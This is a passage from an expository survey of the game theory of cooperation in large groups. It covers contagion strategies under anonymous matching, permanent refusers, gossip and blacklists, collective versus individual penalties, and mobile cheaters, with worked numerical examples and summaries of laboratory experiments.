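With clustering, larger groups still need more rounds, but the number levels off. The number of rounds remains very sensitive to relatedness. Boyd and colleagues cite two genetic estimates of relatedness among present-day foragers, about 0.07 and about 0.01. At 0.01, a group of ten would need some 7,500 rounds instead of 31. A band might share food that often, but it would not fight that many wars.

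Schonmann and Boyd (2016), in *A simple rule for the evolution of contingent cooperation in large groups*, find that modest relatedness is enough for rules that require few contributors, while rules that require nearly everyone need high relatedness. If relatedness (r) is 0.1 and the group is very large, the chance that at least a tenth of a reciprocator's companions are also reciprocators is 39 per cent, and the chance drops to one in a billion for at least nine tenths. But a low requirement helps only if a few contributors can make the project worthwhile for themselves. With b = 3 and c = 1, that takes a third of the group, and the chance of having that many reciprocators is 2.6 per cent.

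The rules that can spread are also the ones free-riders can exploit. Boyd and colleagues find that tolerant reciprocators increase until enough groups contain enough of them for free-riders to do equally well, and the two types then coexist. If the rule requires few contributors, reciprocators remain a minority. These results are a best case for cooperation because the model lets successful groups grow. If group sizes were fixed, the contributors' sacrifice could not spread at all. Boyd and colleagues conclude that widespread cooperation in sizeable groups probably depends on something else, such as a minority who punish free-riders and so induce everyone to contribute.

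### Giving as much as the others give

Members of a real group can also contribute less without stopping altogether. Takezawa and Price (2010) reconsidered the 1988 problem in *Revisiting "The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups"*, this time allowing contributions of any size (continuous reciprocity).

Suppose each reciprocator gives whatever the other members gave on average in the previous round. In a group of ten with one free-rider, the nine reciprocators each see an average of 8/9 of a full contribution and give that much. In the next round they give 8/9 of 8/9, and so on. After ten rounds they give 31 per cent of a full contribution. At δ = 0.9 the free-rider collects 13.5 in total, compared with 20 for contributing throughout, so the gradual response is enough to deter free-riding. It also prevents an accidental absence from bringing the project to a halt.

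Matching the average is a weaker response in larger groups, because one person has less effect on the average. In a group of 100, contributions are still at 90 per cent after ten rounds, and the free-rider collects about 27. With these payoffs, matching the average deters a constant free-rider in groups of up to 21. It still harms innocent members, since the eight other contributors also get less water.

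### How much a group must know about each member

Penalties aimed at individuals avoid this problem, but someone has to find out who deserves them. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, study how much information this requires when accidents can make an honest person look like a cheater. They measure how much a group's observations reveal about its members' conduct, in effect the number of yes-or-no facts learned each round, and divide by the number of members. If this amount per person is much smaller than 1 − δ, the rate at which players discount the future, no equilibrium gives the average member more than a weak incentive to cooperate. This limit holds however the group shares out the information.

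A fixed number of random checks can deter cheating less in a larger group. Suppose a group of 10,000 checks ten people each round and the discount factor δ is 0.99. A cheater has a one-in-1,000 chance of being checked. The heaviest possible penalty moves someone from the best payoff in the game to the worst in every later round, a loss with a present value of about 100 times the difference between the two payoffs. The expected loss from cheating is therefore at most a tenth of that difference. In the ditch example, payoffs run from about −1 for a lone contributor to about 3 for a lone free-rider, so the expected loss is at most 0.4, while staying at home saves about 1. If the same ten checks covered a group of 100, the expected loss could be as much as ten times the difference, or about 40.

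To keep the incentive constant, the number of checks must therefore grow in proportion to the group. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that no other way of gathering information does much better. Random checks can support cooperation once information per person exceeds the discount rate by somewhat more than a factor of log N, which grows slowly with the population. (The N here is everyone in the shared project, so it is the same as n.)

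Whether a group has enough information to single out a free-rider depends on what it observes. If it sees only a total, such as the water level in a ditch, the catch from a shared fishery or the output of a team, it can infer less about each member as the group grows. Online ratings provide a separate report on each trader, so the information grows with the market. Information also grows with the group when people deal in pairs and each sees what their own partner does, but it is then scattered among them.

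### Punishing everyone together

A group that cannot identify cheaters can still threaten to stop cooperating altogether if results are poor. Hume thought this threat enabled two neighbours to drain a shared meadow, because each could see that failing to do his part would mean "the abandoning of the whole project". Hume doubted that a thousand people could manage it, since each would try to leave the burden to the rest.

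Without accidents, the threat could work as well for a thousand people as for two, because any one absence would end the project. With accidents, the group has to tolerate some failures and decide how many. Suppose 10,000 people each contribute to the ditch, one honest contribution in ten fails by bad luck, and everyone stops for good if too few succeed. The table shows three possible cutoffs at δ = 0.99, assuming cooperation is worth 2 a round to each member while it lasts.

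| Successes required | Chance that cheating once tips the result | Chance of stopping although everyone contributed | Expected loss from cheating once |
|---|---|---|---|
| **9,000** | 1.2% | 49% | 0.05 |
| **8,940** | 0.16% | 2.3% | 0.10 |
| **8,850** | 1 in 14 million | about 1 in 2 million | 0.00001 |

At the highest cutoff, a member's contribution matters fairly often, but cooperation is likely to end within a few rounds anyway, so a cheater has little to lose. At the lowest cutoff, cooperation would last, but one person's failure to contribute almost never affects the result. Cheating saves about 1, while the expected loss from it doesn't rise much above 0.10 at any cutoff.

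Checking individuals works far better than penalizing the whole group. If the group examined 60 people a round and permanently excluded anyone whose contribution had failed, cheating would no longer be worthwhile, even though a tenth of the honest people examined would be excluded by mistake. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that the difference is general. With individual penalties, the number of future rounds that players care about must grow roughly in proportion to group size if the amount of information stays fixed. With collective penalties, it must grow almost exponentially.

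The Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers is a cartel of more than 7,000 producers that monitors each member's sales. Members who break its rules may have their syrup impounded, pay a fine or eventually lose their farm. The government backs these penalties, so this is not an exchange based on trust, but it shows that a large group can penalise individual offenders instead of threatening everyone with a price war.

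Identifying the cheaters is not enough if members can only reward those who contribute. In *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games* (2022), Sugaya and Wolitzky suppose that some members will never contribute, whatever the others do. They find that a large population then cannot sustain voluntary contributions, even if members can pay those who contribute. Someone who gives nothing to the project or the rewards still does better than the average member, so others have reason to do the same. Penalties for non-contributors can remove that advantage.

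### Experiments with groups of different sizes

It is hard to compare small and large groups in the laboratory because changing the number of players usually changes the payoffs too. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, kept the main payoffs the same for groups of two, three, four, six and nine. In the basic version, everyone earned 14 if all cooperated and 10 if all defected, while a lone defector earned 18 and a lone cooperator 6. The minimum δ for cooperation was therefore the same at every group size. Each of the 142 participants played 21 games, which lasted a minute on average, and could change their choice at any moment during a game.

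When participants could only cooperate or defect, pairs cooperated 57 per cent of the time and groups of nine 13 per cent. Pairs and groups of three learned to cooperate more in later games, but groups of four or more did not, and they seldom reached full cooperation.

Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute the decline to uncertainty about what the others will do. If each other player is equally likely to start by cooperating or defecting, the chance that all the others start by cooperating is one in two for a member of a pair and one in 256 for a member of a group of nine. In the basic version, this raises the δ at which cooperating is the safer choice from 0.67 to 0.996. The value in the experiment was even higher, about 0.998, so this uncertainty explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

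Players in the experiment could see how many others were cooperating but not who had defected, and they could respond only by defecting against the whole group, which may also have affected the results. In a pair, defecting in response penalises only the defector. The results are therefore good evidence about groups that can only withdraw cooperation from everyone, but they do not show how groups of nine would do if they could penalise individuals.

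In half the sessions, participants could also choose any level of cooperation between none and full. This option strongly reduced cooperation, which counts against the hope that people will use small adjustments to keep a group together. Martínez-Martínez and Normann suggest that intermediate choices caused conflict to escalate.

### When larger groups cooperate more

Other experiments have found the opposite effect of group size. Martínez-Martínez and Normann report that Diederich and colleagues (2016) placed 1,110 people in groups of 10, 40 and 100, and found that larger groups contributed more to a common fund. Nosenzo and colleagues (2015) found that groups of eight contributed more than groups of four when each contribution paid every member a small amount, but less when it paid a large amount.

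Public goods experiments often keep each member's return from a contribution constant, so the contribution's total value rises with group size. If every contribution of 1 pays each member 0.3, each member gains a net 2 when everyone contributes in a group of ten, and 29 in a group of 100. Contributing still costs each person a net 0.7 in either group. The ditch is different because more people must share a fixed amount of water. Whether a larger group has more reason to cooperate therefore depends partly on whether its members have to divide the benefit.

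This advantage has limits, since the hundredth person digging a ditch usually adds less than the fifth. Powers and Lehmann (2016), in *When is bigger better?*, also warn that several mechanisms theorists have credited with supporting large-scale cooperation would quickly lose their effect as groups grew.

A larger group can also help when a project needs only a few volunteers. Peña and Nöldeke (2018), in *Group size effects in social evolution*, analyse games in which payoffs depend on the number of cooperators but not directly on group size. Suppose repairing a sluice takes two people, each volunteer loses 1 unit of payoff, and every member gains 3 if the repair is made. In groups of three, volunteering spreads if at least 21 per cent of the population already volunteers, and it settles at 79 per cent. In groups of ten, it can spread from 6 per cent, because two volunteers are easier to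 find among ten people, but it settles at only 18 per cent. At those settled levels, at least two people volunteer 56 per cent of the time in groups of ten, compared with 88 per cent in groups of three.

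## Exchange among anonymous strangers

When people deal in pairs, a victim can refuse to deal with a cheater again without hurting anybody else, but only if the victim recognises the cheater. Under anonymous matching, N people are paired at random each round. Each person sees what the current partner does, but never learns who the partner is or what that partner did before. Academics who review one another's papers anonymously are in roughly this position. They cannot avoid or expel a colleague who wrote a careless review, because they don't know who it was.

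A victim who cannot identify the cheater can still refuse to help every later partner. In 1992 the economist Michihiro Kandori showed that this crude response can sustain cooperation. Under his contagion strategy, everyone helps until a partner refuses them, and then refuses everybody. A cheater's first victim therefore refuses innocent people, who refuse others, until someone refuses the cheater.

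### One refusal, round by round

Suppose 100 people follow this strategy in the favour game, and Paul refuses to help Maria. He earns 3 in that round instead of 2. Unless Paul and Maria happen to meet again in the next round, they both refuse their new partners, so four people have now stopped helping. The number grows to roughly 8, 15 and 28 over the following three rounds, then more slowly, because people who have stopped helping increasingly meet each other. About three quarters of the population have stopped after seven rounds, and practically everyone after ten.

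Once Paul has refused, he keeps refusing, and he earns 3 whenever he meets someone the contagion has not reached. He earns about 19 in total and nothing afterwards, whereas helping would have earned him 2 in every round. He does better to help if δ is at least 0.83. The table gives the same calculation for larger populations.

| Population | Rounds until most people refuse | Cheater's total before discounting | Lowest δ that deters cheating | Expected number of rounds at that δ |
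|---|---|---|---|---|
| **100** | 7 | 19 | 0.83 | 6 |
| **10,000** | 13 | 39 | 0.92 | 12 |
| **1,000,000** | 20 | 59 | 0.95 | 18 |

Because the number of refusers doubles at first, refusal needs only six or seven more rounds to spread through a population a hundred times larger. The time to spread therefore grows with the logarithm of N, and Wolitzky gives the corresponding condition for deterrence, that (1 − δ) log N be small. Even for eight billion people, the lowest δ that deters cheating in the favour game would be only about 0.97. For any fixed δ, though, deterrence fails in a large enough population. No other arrangement that spreads news through meetings of two could do much better, since at most 2ᵗ people can have heard of an event after t rounds.

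### Why Ellison softened the punishment

These figures are correct only if Maria carries out the threat. Her next partner is almost certainly innocent. Refusing him saves her 1, but four people will then have stopped helping instead of three, which brings the general collapse forward by about 0.4 of a round. Each round before the collapse is worth 3 to someone who refuses, so if she is very patient, the earlier collapse loses her about 1.24, more than she saves. She would rather help and slow the contagion. In a population of 100, the threat is therefore not credible when δ is above about 0.96, even though people with such a high δ care most about the future.

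Kandori solved this by assuming that helping a refuser brings a very large loss, so that Maria would not risk meeting Paul again. Pei (2023), in *Lecture 16*, points out that this loss has to become implausibly large as the population grows. For very patient players in the favour game, the loss would have to rise from 1 to about 24 in a population of 100, and to about 245 in a population of 1,000, because the chance of meeting the one other refuser is so small.

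Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, made the punishment milder instead. At the end of each round everybody sees the same random number, and if it is high enough, they all go back to helping. Pei shows how to set the chance of this amnesty so that a person who has seen no cheating is exactly indifferent between helping and refusing. With 100 people and δ at 0.99, the chance is about 16 per cent a round, so a contagion lasts about six rounds on average.

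If the punishment is just severe enough to deter Paul from starting a contagion, Maria strictly prefers to refuse and pass on one that has already begun. Turning one more person into a refuser affects her later only if she meets somebody whom the contagion would not otherwise have reached, and the more refusers there already are, the fewer such people remain. Starting a contagion therefore harms the person who does it more than spreading one does.

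Ellison also found a way to do without the random number. The players divide the rounds into separate games. With ten games, a refusal in round 1 affects only rounds 11, 21, 31 and so on. If δ is 0.99, the next round of the same game has a weight of 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. This lies between 0.83, above which cheating is no longer worthwhile, and 0.96, above which Maria would no longer retaliate. It's hard to imagine a real community keeping track of ten separate games, but the construction shows that patience alone does not rule out cooperation.

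The amnesty in Ellison's strategy also lets the population recover from an accidental refusal, which under Kandori's strategy eventually ends all help. Wolitzky notes that the population recovers if mistakes become rare while its size stays fixed, but not if it grows while the expected number of mistakes per round stays the same. If each of 10,000 people refuses by mistake once in 10,000 rounds on average, at least one of them starts a new contagion in 63 per cent of rounds.

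### Buyers and sellers

Refusing always saves the refuser something in the favour game, but a buyer who stops trusting sellers may save nothing. *Enforcing social norms* (Deb and González-Díaz, 2019) gives an example in which buyers choose between an expensive and a cheap product and sellers choose how hard to work. If the seller works hard or does not, a buyer of the expensive product gets 2 or −1 respectively, and a buyer of the cheap one gets 1 or 0.

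Suppose there are 50 sellers and one of them cheats a buyer in the first round. The buyer has a 98 per cent chance of meeting an honest seller next, so the expensive product is worth 1.94 to her on average and the cheap one 0.98. Switching to the cheap product would immediately lower her income and spread the contagion. She therefore keeps buying the expensive product, and sellers aren't deterred from cheating.

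Deb and González-Díaz fix this by delaying the punishment. Buyers who are cheated during a long opening phase keep buying the expensive product until the phase ends, then stop. By then a victim can believe that the cheating began in the first round and that the same seller has cheated most other buyers too. Trade would then be about to collapse whatever she does, so she may as well stop buying the expensive product. The argument requires patient traders and a sufficiently large community, and it relies on victims drawing a pessimistic conclusion from a single bad experience.

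### An uncertain number of permanent refusers

Both Kandori and Ellison worried about a different kind of cheater, one who always refuses. Ellison wrote that a single "crazy" player of this kind would make his strategies fail, and that it might be implausible to assume that a large population had none. An amnesty doesn't help, because such a player immediately restarts the contagion.

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, studied anonymous matching when each person has some fixed chance, however small, of being someone who always refuses to cooperate. They proved that cooperation then disappears in every Nash equilibrium as the population size N grows. This holds however patient the others are and whatever strategies they use, including those that don't rely on contagion.

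The proof compares two populations. In the first, Paul is an ordinary person who decides to refuse in every round, and n of the others are permanent refusers. In the second, Paul is also a permanent refuser, so there are n + 1. Nobody can tell these populations apart, because n + 1 people refuse in both. To deter Paul from behaving like a permanent refuser, the others must therefore respond to the total number of refusers, and one extra refuser must noticeably change their response.

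When the number of permanent refusers is uncertain, one more refuser makes very little detectable difference. Sugaya and Wolitzky measure detectability by the largest change that one extra refuser can make to the probability of any event defined by the total number of refusers. If a very large population contains 100 permanent refusers on average, this measure is about 1/√(2π × 100), or 0.04. Even if the others could count refusers perfectly and agreed to stop all help whenever the count passed 100, Paul's refusal would raise the chance that help stops by only four percentage points.

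In the favour game, this limits how often people help. Someone who always refuses gets between 0 and 3 a round, so a change of 0.04 in the probability of any response lowers Paul's payoff by at most 0.12 a round. Each time he refuses when he would otherwise have helped, he saves 1. He will therefore help in at most about 12 per cent of rounds, and the same limit applies to everyone else who has a choice. With 10,000 permanent refusers on average, the limit is 1.2 per cent. The discount factor does not affect the limit, because both the saving and the loss are averages per round over Paul's whole future.

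A larger population makes the problem worse because the number of permanent refusers becomes harder to predict, even though their proportion becomes easier to predict. If one person in a hundred is a permanent refuser, the proportion in a population of a million will be very close to 1 per cent. But the number will typically be 100 or so above or below 10,000, which is enough variation for Paul to go undetected.

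The result is not very informative when few people always refuse. With one permanent refuser on average, detectability is about 0.37, and the limit in the favour game is above 100 per cent. The result also depends on uncertainty about the number of refusers. In an earlier draft, *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) expect that patient players could cooperate if they knew exactly how many of them always refuse, even without knowing which ones. If 10 people in 100 always refused, the other 90 could go on helping everyone and earn about 1.70 a round instead of 2. An eleventh refuser would eventually be noticed. They did not prove this, and a society is unlikely to know the exact number.

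### Partners who recognise each other but rarely meet

Complete anonymity is an extreme assumption. If people recognise one another, each pair can keep its own account, as the two farmers do, and permanent refusal in one pair does not harm the others. But this works only if the same two people meet often enough. In the favour game with δ at 0.99, a cheater gains 1 now and loses 2 at each later meeting with the victim, so cheating is unprofitable only if the expected number of later meetings, after discounting, is at least 0.5. Under random matching, that limits the population to about 200. In a population of a million, the expected number is only about 0.0001.

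Larger populations would need third parties to act, but Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) show in *Communication and Community Enforcement* that third parties cannot learn enough. They again assume that each person may be a permanent refuser. In their model, people can recognise and remember their partners but cannot talk. Cooperation fails in every Nash equilibrium if (1 − δ)N is large, meaning that people deal with others often but rarely with any particular partner.

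A favour carries too little information to identify a cheater quickly. People can learn from contagion that somebody has cheated, but when somebody always has, they need to know who. A partner's choice to help or refuse conveys only one yes-or-no fact each round, and keeping track of N people takes a number of such facts roughly proportional to N. Paul's conduct therefore takes about N rounds to have a real influence on how strangers treat him, which is so late that he has little reason to care.

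The proof also implies that, with δ at 0.99 and one permanent refuser in a hundred, ordinary people in the favour game help in at most 42 per cent of rounds in a population of a million, and at most 4 per cent in a population of 100 million. The true figures could be much lower. According to Wolitzky, also showing everyone the results of a fixed number of random checks each round would not help sustain cooperation, for the same reason as on a large shared project. A record of the next partner's own conduct is different, because it lets each person check that partner's past behaviour before deciding whether to help.

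### What gossip adds

People can tell each other far more than one fact in conversation. Sugaya and Wolitzky describe a simple arrangement in which everyone keeps a blacklist of people who have refused to help an ordinary person. Partners exchange blacklists before they decide whether to help, and they refuse only people who are listed.

Suppose Paul cheats Maria in a population of 100 and keeps refusing to help. Maria tells her next partner about him, and his next victim finds out directly. In this model the news reaches new people exactly as fast as the contagion did, so Paul again collects about 19 before everyone refuses him, and a δ of 0.83 is again enough to deter him. But with gossip people know whom to refuse, so the other 99 go on helping one another, and cooperation can survive permanent refusers. In large populations (1 − δ) log N must be small, as it must for contagion without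 permanent refusers.

Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that the number of different messages a person can send must grow exponentially with the population size, N, so the length of the messages must grow in proportion to N. In a population of 10,000, recording whether each member has cheated would take about as much information as 200 words of plain text. If one person in a hundred cheats, a list of 100 names would be enough. That is manageable for a town, but at the same rate of cheating, the list for a country of 50 million would have half a million names.

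Blacklists must also allow for justified refusals, which the community can do by listing only people who refuse to help a partner who helps them. A harder case arises when someone unexpectedly learns that nearly everyone else will always refuse to help. That person has almost nobody left to cooperate with and no reason to help even an honest stranger. This is very unlikely in a large population, but cooperation can break down just because people worry that others might think it has happened. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's full solution, people cooperate only after learning from one another that enough of them are willing. The strategies are so complicated that they are better evidence that cooperation is possible than of how people achieve it.

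People must also tell the truth. In this model, permanent refusers want others to help them but do not want to do harm for its own sake, and the full solution ensures that what people report about others does not affect their own payoff. Real gossips often have something to gain from what they report. Barron and Guo (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Coordinated Punishments*, study a principal who deals with a series of agents who can talk to each other. In their model, an agent can do no work and then demand payment by threatening to report that the principal cheated. Such threats can destroy cooperation completely, though organisations have ways to deter them. Victims may also keep quiet, as Bob did in Ali and Miller's example.

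### Retreating into smaller groups

People who cannot exchange blacklists can reduce the danger by dealing with fewer others. In their earlier draft, Sugaya and Wolitzky calculate the best group size when people remain anonymous within the group. They assume that players are very patient and that each person's opportunities to trade grow in proportion to the size of the group. Under the contagion strategy, a single permanent refuser eventually ends all cooperation, so a group cooperates for good only if it contains none. If each member is a permanent refuser with probability ε, a group of N contains none with probability (1 − ε)ᴺ, and the best size is about 1/ε.

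If one person in a hundred always refuses, people should therefore form groups of about 100. Even at this size, a group has only a 37 per cent chance of containing no permanent refuser, and someone who could have traded with 10,000 people has only a hundredth as many opportunities.

Under better strategies, each refuser might destroy only part of the cooperation. Sugaya and Wolitzky calculate a limit for strategies that are worth following even for someone who knows the number of permanent refusers. In the favour game, each additional refuser must lower an ordinary person's payoff by at least a third. It is only a conjecture that players could reach that limit, but if they could, the best group size would be about 3/ε, or 300 in the example.

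In the account given here, even perfectly patient people would keep to small groups, and the groups would grow only if permanent refusers became rarer. Economists usually explain small circles of trust by impatience, since people who seldom meet have too little to lose. If impatience were the reason, people who cared more about the future would trust a wider circle.

### How much depends on the assumptions

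The result depends mostly on the assumption that refusal is permanent. Someone who occasionally refuses by accident is less of a threat, since everyone can expect that person to help after an amnesty. But accidents can also prevent cooperation in large populations. The same draft shows that if recognisable players each refuse by accident with a fixed probability every round, they cannot cooperate without talking when (1 − δ)N^(1/4) is large. This result covers fewer cases than the one for permanent refusers, because the fourth root of N grows slowly.

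The refusers might be wicked, unable to help, or convinced that nobody else will. The anonymous result depends on their not responding to how others treat them and on their number being hard to predict. It still holds for people who have a choice if the population includes others with fixed habits, such as always helping. It seems safe to assume that a city has a few people who never return a favour to a stranger, but it is less clear that they go on refusing for ever.

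The assumption of random matching is easier to doubt. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that the anonymous result still holds when some pairs are more likely to meet than others, but in the favour game their condition allows the most likely pair to be only about 22 per cent more likely to meet than the least likely. Farmers meet their neighbours hundreds of times as often as they meet people across the county. The theorem therefore applies best to a crowd whose members mix widely, and it does not rule out cooperation within small groups of people who meet often.

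The theorem also assumes that a player gains more by cheating in every encounter. Beraldo and Sugden (2015) study anonymous strangers who can decline to take part, and for whom mutual cooperation is occasionally worth more than cheating a cooperator. Cooperation can then persist without records, reputation or retaliation, because the option of staying out keeps cheating from becoming too common. Their result gives less reason to expect cooperation in the favour game, where refusing always saves 1.

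### Laboratory strangers

Experimenters can keep participants anonymous to one another by pairing them at random through computers. *Group size and cooperation among strangers* (Duffy and Xie, 2016) summarises two such studies from 2009. In the first, John Duffy and Jack Ochs had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma of uncertain length. Participants who kept the same partner learned to cooperate with experience, while those who met anonymous strangers did not develop a cooperative norm. In the second, Gabriele Camera and Marco Casari varied what participants could see of others' choices and found that more information could lead to significantly more cooperation.

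Strangers might fail to cooperate because they don't understand that their own refusal can spread until others refuse them, or because they doubt that others will behave as the theory predicts. Duffy and Xie separated these explanations by replacing people with computer programs. Each population had 12 players, and in most sessions 11 of them were programs that followed the contagion strategy. The human participants knew this. After each round the game had a 75 per cent chance of continuing, so it lasted four rounds on average. Each session contained about 18 games.

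In each round, the 12 players played in random groups of two, three or six. Each player earned 1 if everyone in the group cooperated, but a player always earned a fixed amount more by defecting than by cooperating. The table shows how often the human participants cooperated.

| People among the 12 players | Size of each group | Extra earned by defecting | Does contagion deter defection in theory? | Cooperation |
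|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 2 | 0.3 | Yes | 69% |
| **1** | 2 | 0.5 | No | 36% |
| **1** | 3 | 0.6 | No | 44% |
| **1** | 6 | 0.5 | Yes | 80% |
| **1** | 6 | 0.6 | Yes | 80% |
| **2** | 6 | 0.5 | Yes | 42% |
| **6** | 6 | 0.5 | Yes | 6% and 10% |

People who faced only programs understood the threat fairly well. They cooperated much more often when contagion made defection unprofitable, and they cooperated 87 per cent of the time in the second half of the first session with groups of six. The pairs with an extra payoff of 0.3 are close to the running example, because a favour in those pairs was worth about 3.3 times what it cost.

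Larger groups helped in Duffy and Xie's experiment, although groups of nine did much worse than pairs in the experiment by Martínez-Martínez and Normann. Duffy and Xie kept the population at 12 whatever the group size. In groups of six, five others see each defection at once, so the contagion spreads much faster than it does through pairs.

With a second person in the population, cooperation fell by about half. In the last three games, three of the nine pairs of people always cooperated, three always defected, and three were in between. With six people, cooperation almost disappeared, although the payoffs and the theoretical prediction had not changed. Duffy and Xie conclude that participants could work out the payoffs, and that cooperation fell because they were uncertain what other people would do. The comparison supports this conclusion, though only four populations had six people. None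 of the sessions tested pairs drawn from a population with more than one person, which would be closest to Kandori's model.

These results are evidence against contagion as an explanation of how real strangers cooperate, because it failed among six people for whom the theory said it could work. They do not confirm the theorem about permanent refusers, which concerns much larger populations, and the participants who always defected may have learned to expect defection. An experiment that Camera and colleagues published in 2012, which Duffy and Xie also describe, found that anonymous strangers playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma used widely differing strategies. A person in such a population cannot rely on a refusal to spread in the way Kandori's strategy requires.

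Duffy, Xie and Yong-Ju Lee reported in 2013 that randomly matched strangers in a laboratory experiment trusted each other more, and repaid that trust more often, when they could see information about past play. This seems to fit the theory of gossip, but the experimenters supplied the information, so participants could not lie about a former partner or threaten to do so.

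## Cheaters who move on or return under a new name

Exclusion deters cheating only if an outcast does worse than a newcomer. In the favour game, a farmer who cheats a neighbour gains 1, but if his village then shuns him, he loses the 2 a round he could have earned there. If the next village welcomes him as it would any stranger, he has lost nothing and can cheat again. Most of those expelled in the laboratory had nowhere better to go, but people outside the laboratory often do, and on the internet they can return to the same place under a new name.

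### Cheaters who travel

In the early 1990s Lee Dugatkin modelled "con artists", who cheat in one group and then leave for another. The number of groups matters because a con artist who runs out of new ones has to return to people who remember him. Suppose each group shuns him for 60 rounds after he cheats it, and moving takes no time. With 20 groups, he collects 20 favours every 60 rounds. If each favour is worth 3 points, he averages 1 point a round, less than the 2 he would earn by settling down and being honest. With more than 40 groups, he averages more than 2.

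In *The evolution of cooperation in mobile organisms* (1993), Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar studied animals that cooperate in pairs and look for new partners when a pair breaks up. How well cheaters do depends partly on how long it takes to find a new partner. Suppose honest partners each gain 2 a round for ten rounds and then search for *s* rounds, while a cheater gains 3 from one round with each partner before searching again. Honest partners average 20/(10 + *s*) a round and the cheater averages 3/(1 + *s*). Honest partners do better if *s* is more than about 0.6, because the cheater has to search after every favour. If honest partnerships last only two rounds, honest partners also search often, and they do better only if *s* is more than 2.

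Enquist and Leimar concluded that mobility restricts cooperation, and that mobile animals need a further defence against free-riders. Gibbons et al. object that this analysis follows individuals and ignores how a whole cluster of cooperators might come to resist invasion.

The cost of moving has a similar effect to search time. In *The impact of mobility costs on cooperation and welfare*, cooperators clean up the pollution around them, and defectors try to settle near them. Defectors move much more than cooperators, and over a wider range of costs, so a moderate cost falls mainly on defectors. A very high cost stops everyone from moving, including cooperators who want to get away.

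### Victims who walk away

The freedom to leave can also protect the victim. *Principles of cooperation across systems* (Aktipis, 2015) describes simulations of a strategy called Walk Away, whose players always cooperate but leave any partner who defects. They need no memory of past partners and no information about new ones. Walk Away did better than every other strategy tested, including tit-for-tat. A tit-for-tat player stays with a partner who always defects and earns nothing, while a Walk Away player loses one favour and looks for someone else. Leaving also produces assortment, since cooperators stay with each other.

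This seems to contradict Enquist and Leimar, but in both models defectors did better than cooperators only when finding a new partner was easy. Aktipis thinks the different conclusions may come from the style of modelling and the rule for ending a partnership. Enquist and Leimar set a maximum length, whereas Aktipis's pairs could stay together until someone left or something else separated them. The calculation above suggests this difference would matter, since longer honest partnerships need less search time to protect them.

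Aktipis also tried the rule in groups that shared a public good. Each member left if too few others cooperated, then wandered until they met another group. Roving defectors dominated at first, but stable groups of cooperators later took over under most conditions tested, as long as cooperators left groups that were more than half defectors.

The University of Oldenburg's *Safe havens for cooperation* describes a model in which cooperators who leave a place too quickly reduce overall cooperation.

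Experiments have had mixed results on whether people can sustain cooperation by leaving cheaters. In *Sustained cooperation by running away from bad behavior*, participants could leave their neighbourhood at any time but could not identify anyone or know what they would find elsewhere, and cooperation lasted a long time. In the public goods experiments of *Mobility and Cooperation*, the more cooperative people kept moving away from the less cooperative ones, who kept trying to join cooperative groups and free-ride on them. Leaving probably helps less when cheaters can easily follow.

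### Why new partners hold back

*Voluntarily Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara, 2005) analyses a very large population in which either partner can end a partnership after any round. Both then get new partners immediately, and nobody knows anything about a new partner's past. People also die at random, so being without a partner is not a sign of having cheated.

In this population, people cannot all trust a new partner immediately. If they did, a cheater could go from one victim to the next and earn 3 in every round. Victims could not hurt the cheater by leaving, because the cheater was leaving anyway.

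The solution is for new partners to refuse to help each other in the first round. Suppose they then help from the second round on, and leave anyone who departs from this pattern. If each person has a 0.9 chance of surviving to the next round, a pair has a 0.81 chance of surviving together. Someone who refuses in the second round gains 1, but then has to spend the next round with a new partner, when neither helps. An honest person would have earned 2 in that round if both partners had survived, so the cheater's expected loss is 0.81 × 2 = 1.62. After that round, the cheater and the honest person have the same prospects. The loss exceeds the gain, so one round of refusal is enough to deter cheating.

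The delay also hurts honest people, who go through it whenever a partner dies. About 19 per cent of all rounds are the first round of a partnership, so the average payoff is 1.62, or 81 per cent of the 2 they would get if partners always helped. The table shows how much worse this gets when favours are worth less and *c* is still 1.

| Benefit of a favour (*b*) | Rounds of holding back needed | Share of the full payoff left |
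|---|---|---|
| **3** | 1 | 81% |
| **2** | 2 | 66% |
| **1.5** | 4 | 43% |
| **1.25** | 14 | 5% |

If *b* is below about 1.23, no delay is long enough to deter cheating. With *b* = 3 and partners who cannot leave, permanent refusal deters cheating if each person's survival chance is at least 0.58. When partners can leave, one round of holding back deters cheating only if that chance is at least 0.71. Longer delays lower this minimum towards 0.58 without reaching it.

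Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara show that people with different delays can also coexist. Those who wait longer sometimes exploit those who start helping early, but the early helpers lose less time when they meet someone like themselves. If new partners can talk before they begin, the stable outcome is the shortest delay that deters cheating.

### Gifts, searches and crowded friendships

An exchange of gifts between new partners can replace the delay, as can anything else that makes a fresh start expensive. In the running example, each gift has to cost the giver about 1.24, since a cheater has a 0.81 chance of buying one that an honest person would not have needed. The gifts must also be worth little to those who receive them. If a gift were worth what it cost, the gift a cheater received from each new partner would make up for the one they gave, and starting again would cost nothing.

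With worthless gifts of this size, people keep about 88 per cent of the full payoff, compared with 81 per cent under a one-round delay. Gifts do better because people can choose their exact size, whereas a delay has to last a whole round, which is longer than necessary here.

Difficulty in finding a partner has the same effect. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara compare it to a theory of unemployment in which workers do not shirk because a dismissed worker may be out of work for a while. In the example, if people without a partner fail to find one in at least 41 per cent of rounds, new partners can trust each other from the start. At 41 per cent, the average payoff is again about 88 per cent of the maximum, because a cheater's expected loss from searching is just enough to deter cheating.

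People usually have several relationships at once. *Cooperation in Anonymous Dynamic Social Networks* (Lucier, Rogers and Immorlica, 2013) studies a population in which each person treats all their current partners alike and anyone can pass for a newcomer. People who cooperate gradually gain cooperative partners, while cheaters lose theirs after every round. Because finding new partners takes time, people have a reason to keep the ones they have.

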